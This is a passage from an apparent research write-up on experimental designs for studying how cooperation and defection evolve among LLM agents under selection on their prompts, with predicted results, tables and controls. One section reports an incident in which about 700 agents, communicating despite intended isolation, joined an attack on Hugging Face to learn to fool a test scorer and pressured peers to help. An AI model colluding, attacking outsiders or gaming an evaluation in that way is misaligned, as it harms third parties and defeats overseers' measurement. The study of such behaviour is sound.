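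The scripted histories are good evidence that conformity causes this favouritism. The size of the effect is less certain, because each condition had only four to eight societies and the results depended on the wording of the prompt. In GPT-4.1 mini, for example, a plainer prompt removed the effect of history. The main decisions also measured only how agents shared points, so they don't show whether agents would harm outsiders as well as give them nothing.

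Chen's program never copied or removed agents according to their success, so selection between groups did not produce this favouritism. Conformity could still affect such selection, because groups may stay different even when many agents move between them if newcomers adopt the behaviour they see around them. But those differences depend on the agents' records of past rounds, so a program that copied only their prompts would not pass them on.

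### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI cooperated closely with one another while harming an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

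Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to gain information for what they called the "collective". Others recruited agents for this, sometimes under considerable pressure. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task.

The agents may have lost little by making these sacrifices. Recruiters often looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many agents believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score left to lose and that its experiment could save hundreds of others. If an agent loses almost nothing by helping, even a weak tendency to help could lead it to make the sacrifice.

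The agents' cooperation does not show that competition between groups selected for self-sacrifice. Nobody was copying the more successful groups during the incident, and METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training. In a November news report, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses. Training may have made the agents too ready to agree with others, they may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, or developers may have trained them to earn rewards as a group. The third is closest to group scoring, but nobody has shown that it explains these cases.

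### Scoring members, rivals and outsiders separately

An experiment on cooperation should measure how agents treat members of their own group, members of rival groups and outsiders that the program never copies. The experimenter can use simulated customers and bystanders with fixed prompts as the outsiders. Their losses should not affect the score the program uses to choose which agents to copy, unless the experiment is testing the effect of counting them. If customers can influence which agents are copied, customers and bystanders need separate scores.

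Agents should face the same decision with each kind of recipient, and they should be able to take points as well as give them. In these invented results, four populations treat their own members equally well:

| Population | Points to a member | Points to a rival | Points to a non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous to everyone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Favours its own group | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks rivals | 8 | −5 | 2 |
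| Exploits outsiders | 8 | 2 | −5 |

A cooperation score based only on play within groups would be 8 for every population. Averaging over all recipients would still give the last two populations the same score. If agents could only give points, those two would look much like the population that merely favours its own group.

The experimenter should give the same tests to the neutral control and to the founding prompts, because a language model may favour its own group before selection begins.

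Some harm will fall on parties the experimenter did not think to include. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, so even a perfect record of the agents' test scores would not have shown the attack on it. The experimenter also needs to log and review what agents do outside the game.

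## How to vary population structure to find where selection produces defection

Waibel and colleagues' test of Hamilton's rule was convincing because they crossed five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and could say beforehand where altruism should appear. The same approach works for agents with heritable prompts. The experiment described here keeps the donation game at b = 3 and c = 1 and varies three features of the population:

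- assortment a, the share of groups that consist entirely of copies of one prompt (0, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5 or 0.8)
- the range of competition, which is either an agent's own group or the whole population
- group reproduction, meaning that the program also copies whole groups according to their average score (off or on)

Crossing them gives 20 combinations, or cells. With 20 runs in each, as in the robot experiment, there are 400 runs.

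### The agents and their decision

An agent decides whether to donate without seeing its partner's name, record or messages, and it keeps no memory of earlier games. This rules out reciprocity, reputation and greenbeards. It also means the experiment needs far fewer model calls. Since an agent with a given prompt faces the same decision in every game, the experimenter can sample that decision 20 times for each new prompt, record how often the agent donates, and have an ordinary program simulate the games using that donation rate.

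Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in single games, so a population founded on bland instructions might contain no cooperators. A better founding population has 15 copies each of 20 prompts, ten that make the model donate at least 90% of the time and ten that make it donate at most 10% of the time.

These prompts should also differ in wording. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write strategies either for an openly described game or for a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs with the game prompts and 24% with the scenario prompts. If all the cooperative founders had prompts in one style and all the defecting founders had prompts in another, an effect of style could be mistaken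 for selection on cooperation.

The model may also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to helping, such as its place in the list. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* addressed a similar problem by retesting robots with an invisible partner to measure how often they helped by accident. The experimenter can offer the model the same two options without mentioning a partner, and can also swap their order.

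### One generation

The population has 300 agents in 30 groups of ten. Each generation has five steps:

1. The program forms the groups. In a share a of them, it draws one agent at random and fills all ten places with copies of its prompt. It fills the other groups with separate random draws. The five levels of assortment therefore require 0, 6, 10, 15 and 24 clone groups.
2. Every agent plays once with each of its nine group-mates. Its score is its average payoff per game.
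3. If group reproduction is on, the program draws 30 groups, with replacement, and copies each one whole. A group's chance of being drawn is proportional to 10 plus its average score.
4. The program draws 300 parents with chances proportional to 10 plus their own scores. It draws them either from the whole population or, if competition is within groups, ten from each group.
5. A language model rewrites 5% of the new prompts. The agents then return to a common pool.

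Each agent belongs to only one group per generation, so that the luck of group composition does not average out.

Returning the agents to a pool keeps assortment at its assigned value. If copied groups stayed together, relatedness would build up inside them, and turning on group reproduction would also raise a. The drawback is that the experiment leaves out the persistent, splitting groups of Traulsen and Nowak's model.

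Not counting the founders, each run of 25 generations needs about 360 rewritten prompts and 7,200 test decisions, compared with 67,500 decisions if the model played every game itself. Vallinder and Hughes paid between $0.09 and $10.21 per run, depending on the model, and each run works out to about 1,500 calls. At those 2024 prices, the 400 runs would cost roughly $200 with the cheapest model and $20,000 with the most expensive.

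### The predicted direction in each cell

When agents compete across the whole population and groups do not reproduce, the cooperators' lead over defectors is ab − c, which here equals 3a − 1. For the other cells, we need to split this lead into selection within groups and selection between groups.

Inside a group of ten, a defector earns c + b/9, or 1.33, more points than a cooperator. A fraction 0.9(1 − a) of the population's variation lies within groups, so selection within groups contributes −1.2(1 − a). The remaining fraction, 0.1 + 0.9a, lies between groups. An all-cooperator group averages 2 points more than an all-defector group, so selection between groups contributes 0.2 + 1.8a. These contributions sum to 3a − 1.

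If agents compete only within their own group, the between-group part of selection disappears, and group reproduction restores it. If agents already compete across the whole population, adding group reproduction counts that part twice.

In the table, C means that cooperators should spread, D that defectors should, and a question mark that theory gives no dependable sign.

| Assortment a | Whole population, groups do not reproduce | Own group, groups do not reproduce | Own group, groups reproduce | Whole population, groups reproduce |
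|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D (−1.00) | D (−1.20) | D (−1.00) | D (−0.80) |
| 0.2 | D (−0.40) | D (−0.96) | ? (−0.40) | ? (+0.16) |
| 0.33 | ? (0) | D (−0.80) | ? (0) | C (+0.80) |
| 0.5 | C (+0.50) | D (−0.60) | ? (+0.50) | C (+1.60) |
| 0.8 | C (+1.40) | D (−0.24) | C (+1.40) | C (+3.04) |

When half the population cooperates, a value of 1 corresponds to a change of about 2.3 percentage points per generation.

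Two of the cells with question marks have a predicted effect of zero. The other three have a predicted sign, but it would reverse if group reproduction were half or twice as strong as intended. That could easily happen in a real experiment, for example because the program copies groups less often than it copies individuals.

In the column where defectors always win, cooperation should decline even at a = 0.8, when four-fifths of the groups contain only copies of one prompt, because a clone group that does well cannot take places from any other group. *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* reports a similar pattern in bacteria, where richer supplies raised the fitness of cooperators relative to cheats but never made them fitter than cheats, because all the competition took place within populations.

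Competition can also be partly local, for example if a platform reserves some places for each team. *Kin Selection in the RNA World* (Levin and West, 2017) studied this for early self-copying molecules, and its condition for cooperation is equivalent to measuring relatedness relative to an agent's competitors. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation needs r above 0.5 when half the competition is local and above 0.71 when four-fifths of it is. These thresholds are slightly higher in groups as small as ten. An experimenter who finds the switch to cooperation at 0.5, instead of the 0.33 expected without local competition, should therefore check for local competition they had overlooked.

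If the agents always did exactly what their prompts said, one could calculate all of these results without using a language model. The experiment tests that calculation's assumptions: that prompts control behaviour, that rewritten prompts keep their parents' tendencies, and that enough variation survives for selection to act on.

### A model experiment in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues' market shows how to check such assumptions, although its agents did arithmetic and could not help one another. All 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and began with slightly different versions of one short prompt. In each of 25 rounds, all received the same problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. The accuracy market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, five times what an answer earned, while the token market charged them for output instead.

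To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt. The program told the model to vary the prompt but did not tell it what the market paid for. In the neutral condition, the program removed two random agents per round and picked parents for their replacements at random. Turnover was therefore at least as high as in the markets, which had 0.74 and 1.99 replacements per round.

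The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

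The surviving prompts are easy to interpret. Those from the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and those from the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as one observation because agents in a run inherit from the same few ancestors. In eight of the ten token runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder, so its 20 agents were closer to one observation than to 20 independent ones. They also used the same ten sets of problems in all three conditions. In the cooperation experiment, run one should likewise start from the same founding prompts in every cell, so that an unusual set of founders affects all cells alike.

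Token use in the accuracy market rose significantly between the first round and the last, but it also rose in the neutral runs, and the final levels in the two conditions did not differ significantly. Without the neutral runs, the rise would have looked like selection for longer working, but with them, it remains open whether selection increased token use. The experiment is good evidence that selection moved accuracy in both directions, because accuracy ended significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, and significantly lower in the token market than in the neutral runs. The experiment covers one model and one task, with settings that the researchers had partly tuned in a pilot.

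### What drift from rewriting would do to a cooperation study

The neutral rise in accuracy had a p-value of 0.039 on its own and 0.117 after correction for the paper's twelve tests. With only ten runs, the corrected value is not proof that rewriting had no effect.

Suppose that rewriting alone raised cooperation by the same amount, 29 points. A selected population that went from 38% to 67% would then show no effect of selection, and one that stayed at 38% would be evidence of selection against cooperation. The effect of selection is the difference between selected and neutral runs, so a graph of the selected runs alone cannot show it.

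The size of the drift also determines how often the program can afford to rewrite prompts. In the neutral runs, 48 replacements in a population of 20 amount to 2.4 complete turnovers, so accuracy rose by about 12 points per turnover. If rewriting moved cooperation that fast and the program rewrote every new prompt, drift would be stronger than selection in all 20 cells of the table. With 5% of prompts rewritten, it would add only 0.6 points per generation. Even this would shift the apparent threshold in the first column from a = 0.33 to about 0.25. (Drift towards defection would shift it upwards by the same amount.)

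Cooperation could plausibly drift a lot, because small differences in wording can have a large effect on it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only how the prompt represented a matched persona, and GPT-5.2's cooperation in a two-agent prisoner's dilemma shifted by 75.2 percentage points (*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*).

In the neutral arm of the cooperation experiment, the program forms groups, plays the games and rewrites prompts as usual, but draws parents at random. Where group reproduction is on, it also draws the groups at random. There should be neutral runs at every level of assortment, with group reproduction both off and on, because clone groups increase the effect of chance. When half the population cooperates, forming the groups changes the cooperators' share by about 3 percentage points in a typical generation at a = 0, and by about 8 at a = 0.8, where 24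 random draws fill most of the population.

### Shuffled partners and uninformed agents

Raising a brings cooperators together, but it also adds clone groups, leaves fewer distinct prompts in each generation and makes luck more important. The shuffled-partner arm keeps these other effects and removes only the assortment in play. The program forms the same groups and uses them for competition and group reproduction, but each agent plays with nine partners drawn from the whole population.

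Cooperators should then lose in all 20 cells. Their donations reach cooperators and defectors equally, and a group with more cooperators has a lower average score because more of its members give up points by donating. If cooperation still rises at a = 0.5 with shuffled partners, the cause cannot be who meets whom. It is more likely to be an error in the copying program or drift from rewriting.

Another arm changes what the agents are told. In the main experiment, the prompt gives the payoffs and the rule that higher scorers leave more copies, much as Vallinder and Hughes told their agents. The prompt in the uninformed arm omits both. It might contain only a question about whether the agent wants to use part of its budget to check another agent's answer. The program still subtracts one point for each check and gives the partner three. The model that rewrites the prompts should get no information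 about the scoring in either arm.

One sentence about the goal can change behaviour as much as many generations of selection. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game with zero risk and neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18.0 of its 40 units, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19.9. When the prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, they contributed 0.3 and 1.4. If such a sentence appears in the prompts of only some cells, its effect will hide the effect of population structure.

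Even informed agents should not learn the value of a. If they knew it, they could work out a threshold for themselves, like Kundu and colleagues' models, and switch from defection to cooperation exactly where Hamilton's rule predicts, without any selection.

If the switch appears near 1/3 in both arms, selection probably caused it. If informed agents defect in every cell and uninformed agents do not, the explanation of the game has probably overridden the heritable part of the prompt. In that case, the uninformed agents' results are better evidence of what selection does, while the informed agents' results are better evidence of how the model would behave if it understood its situation.

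### Checking that the treatment worked

When a is set to 0.5 in the program, the actual difference between how often cooperators and defectors meet cooperators can be higher or lower. The experimenter should therefore estimate relatedness from the match log in every generation and plot results against this estimate. The estimate becomes erratic when either type is nearly gone, so it is sensible to leave out generations in which one type makes up less than about 5% of the population.

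The payoffs also need checking, because Hamilton's rule concerns numbers of copies, and the copying rule determines how many copies a point yields. For competition across the whole population without group reproduction, one can regress each agent's expected number of copies on how often it donated and how often it received a donation. Under the copying rule above, when half the population cooperates, an agent that always donates should leave about 0.09 fewer copies than one that never does, and always receiving should add about 0.27. If always receiving added only 0.18, the effective ratio of benefit to cost would be 2 and the threshold would be one-half.

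Such a discrepancy is likely if the experimenter replaces the proportional rule with one that keeps the top half. Help then greatly benefits an agent just below the cutoff but does nothing for one that would have survived anyway.

It is better to estimate selection from expected copies than from actual ones. The program knows every agent's chance of becoming a parent, so the estimate can exclude random variation in which agents are drawn. This matters most in cells where the predicted effect is weak, such as −0.24 for a = 0.8 with competition inside groups. By a rough calculation, detecting that effect from the final share of cooperators would require about 70 runs, so 20 would be too few.

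With these numbers, the Price equation splits each generation's change into selection between groups, selection within groups and a transmission term, which here consists of the effect of rewriting. To get this mutation term, the experimenter takes each rewritten prompt's tested cooperation minus its parent's, and averages over all new agents, counting unchanged copies as zero. At a = 0.5, with half the population cooperating, competition across the whole population, no group reproduction and an upward drift like the one above, the expected result is:

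| Source of change | Change in cooperation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selection between groups | +2.5 |
| Selection within groups | −1.4 |
| Mutation | +0.6 |
| Total | +1.7 |

About a third of the increase in this example comes from rewriting. A graph of cooperation over time would show only the total.

Chance variation in test scores can bias the measured mutation term. With 20 test decisions per prompt, some prompts will look more cooperative than they are, and in cells where selection favours cooperation, the program will copy these more often. Their rewritten offspring will tend to score lower because the parents' scores were inflated by chance, so rewriting appears to reduce cooperation even when it has no effect. Testing each parent again at the same time as its offspring removes this error.

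In a game with reputations or repeated rounds, how much an agent cooperates depends on its partners as well as its prompt. Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing new agents' strategies while keeping the background population fixed, which would separate a bias in rewriting from the effect of a change in partners.

### Reading the outcomes

Suppose first that defectors spread only where the table predicts. When competition spans the whole population and groups don't reproduce, cooperation falls at assortment levels of 0 and 0.2 and rises at 0.5 and 0.8. When competition is confined to groups, cooperation falls at every level, but it recovers at high assortment if those groups reproduce. With shuffled partners, it falls everywhere. This pattern would be hard to attribute to a quirk of the model, since the same model and founding prompts produce opposite results in different columns.

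The two cells with a predicted effect of zero should show little average change but large differences between runs, as Waibel and colleagues' robots did at their threshold. In the robot populations, altruism ended closer to zero the further relatedness was below c/b (a correlation of 0.64), and closer to 100% the further it was above c/b (0.81). Cooperation among the agents should likewise be less common at a = 0 than at a = 0.2.

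If defection takes over in all the cells, the experimenter should check the neutral runs first. If cooperation declines there too, the cause is probably the base model or the rewriting. A model that defects by default may need a firm instruction to donate, and a loose paraphrase can easily weaken that instruction. Rewriting fewer prompts, or changing the rewriting instruction until cooperation stays level in the neutral runs, may solve the problem. If cooperation is already level in the neutral runs, selection is producing the defection, and the experimenter should check realised assortment, how many copies a donation is worth, and whether some competition is accidentally local.

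Cooperation in every cell can mean that the lineages varied too little for selection to act on. In Huynh and colleagues' study, Grok 4.20 contributed 36.7 of its 40 units at zero risk even when told that only its own payoff mattered. If no prompt can make a model defect, all lineages behave alike and population structure cannot matter. The founding tests should reveal this before the first generation. If agents given the prompts written to produce defection still donate most of the time, cooperation varies too little for the experiment.

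Asking a model which action has the higher payoff cannot replace these tests. Several of the models in Huynh and colleagues' study correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher average payoff, and changed their answers as the risk changed, but contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk.

A resistant model is still an interesting finding, because it suggests that selection on prompts would have trouble producing defection in that game, at least with wordings that the rewriting step can reach. This resistance offers no protection if users also choose between models, because they could then replace the model with a more compliant one. Zúñiga Bolívar found that outcomes varied more with the company behind a model than with its generation, though the study covered only three companies. The experimenter should at least repeat the first column with a model from another company.

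### Moving evolved lineages into another structure

At the end of a run, a population with high assortment may cooperate because its prompts have changed or because the current set-up makes the agents cooperate. Moving the prompts to a different set-up distinguishes between these explanations. Biologists similarly swap plants between two habitats to see which differences persist.

The experimenter takes prompts from the final generation at a = 0.8 and at a = 0, with competition across the whole population and no group reproduction, and tests both sets again under identical conditions. Then the program fills half of a new population with each set and runs it in both structures with rewriting turned off. If the first set always donates and the second never does, the theory gives these averages:

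| New structure | Cooperators at the start | After one generation | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 50% | 48% | 28% |
| a = 0.8 | 50% | 53% | 78% |

The speed of the change helps distinguish selection from agents reacting to the new structure. Each prompt should donate as often just after the move as before it, because nothing in the agents' instructions reveals the structure. The population's cooperation should then change gradually as some prompts leave more copies than others. If donations drop before the program has copied any prompts, the agents are reacting to their new circumstances, probably because their instructions contain some clue about the structure.

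As in the switch from group scores to individual scores, the population has to include defectors at the start, and the run has to be long enough for them to spread. If only 5% of the new population defected, cooperators at a = 0 would take about 35 generations to fall below half.

Experimenters can also run the same prompts on a different base model. If prompts that produce cooperation in one model produce defection in another, the evolved text depends on the first model's weights. Its success is then weak evidence of how the lineage would fare after the company updates the model.
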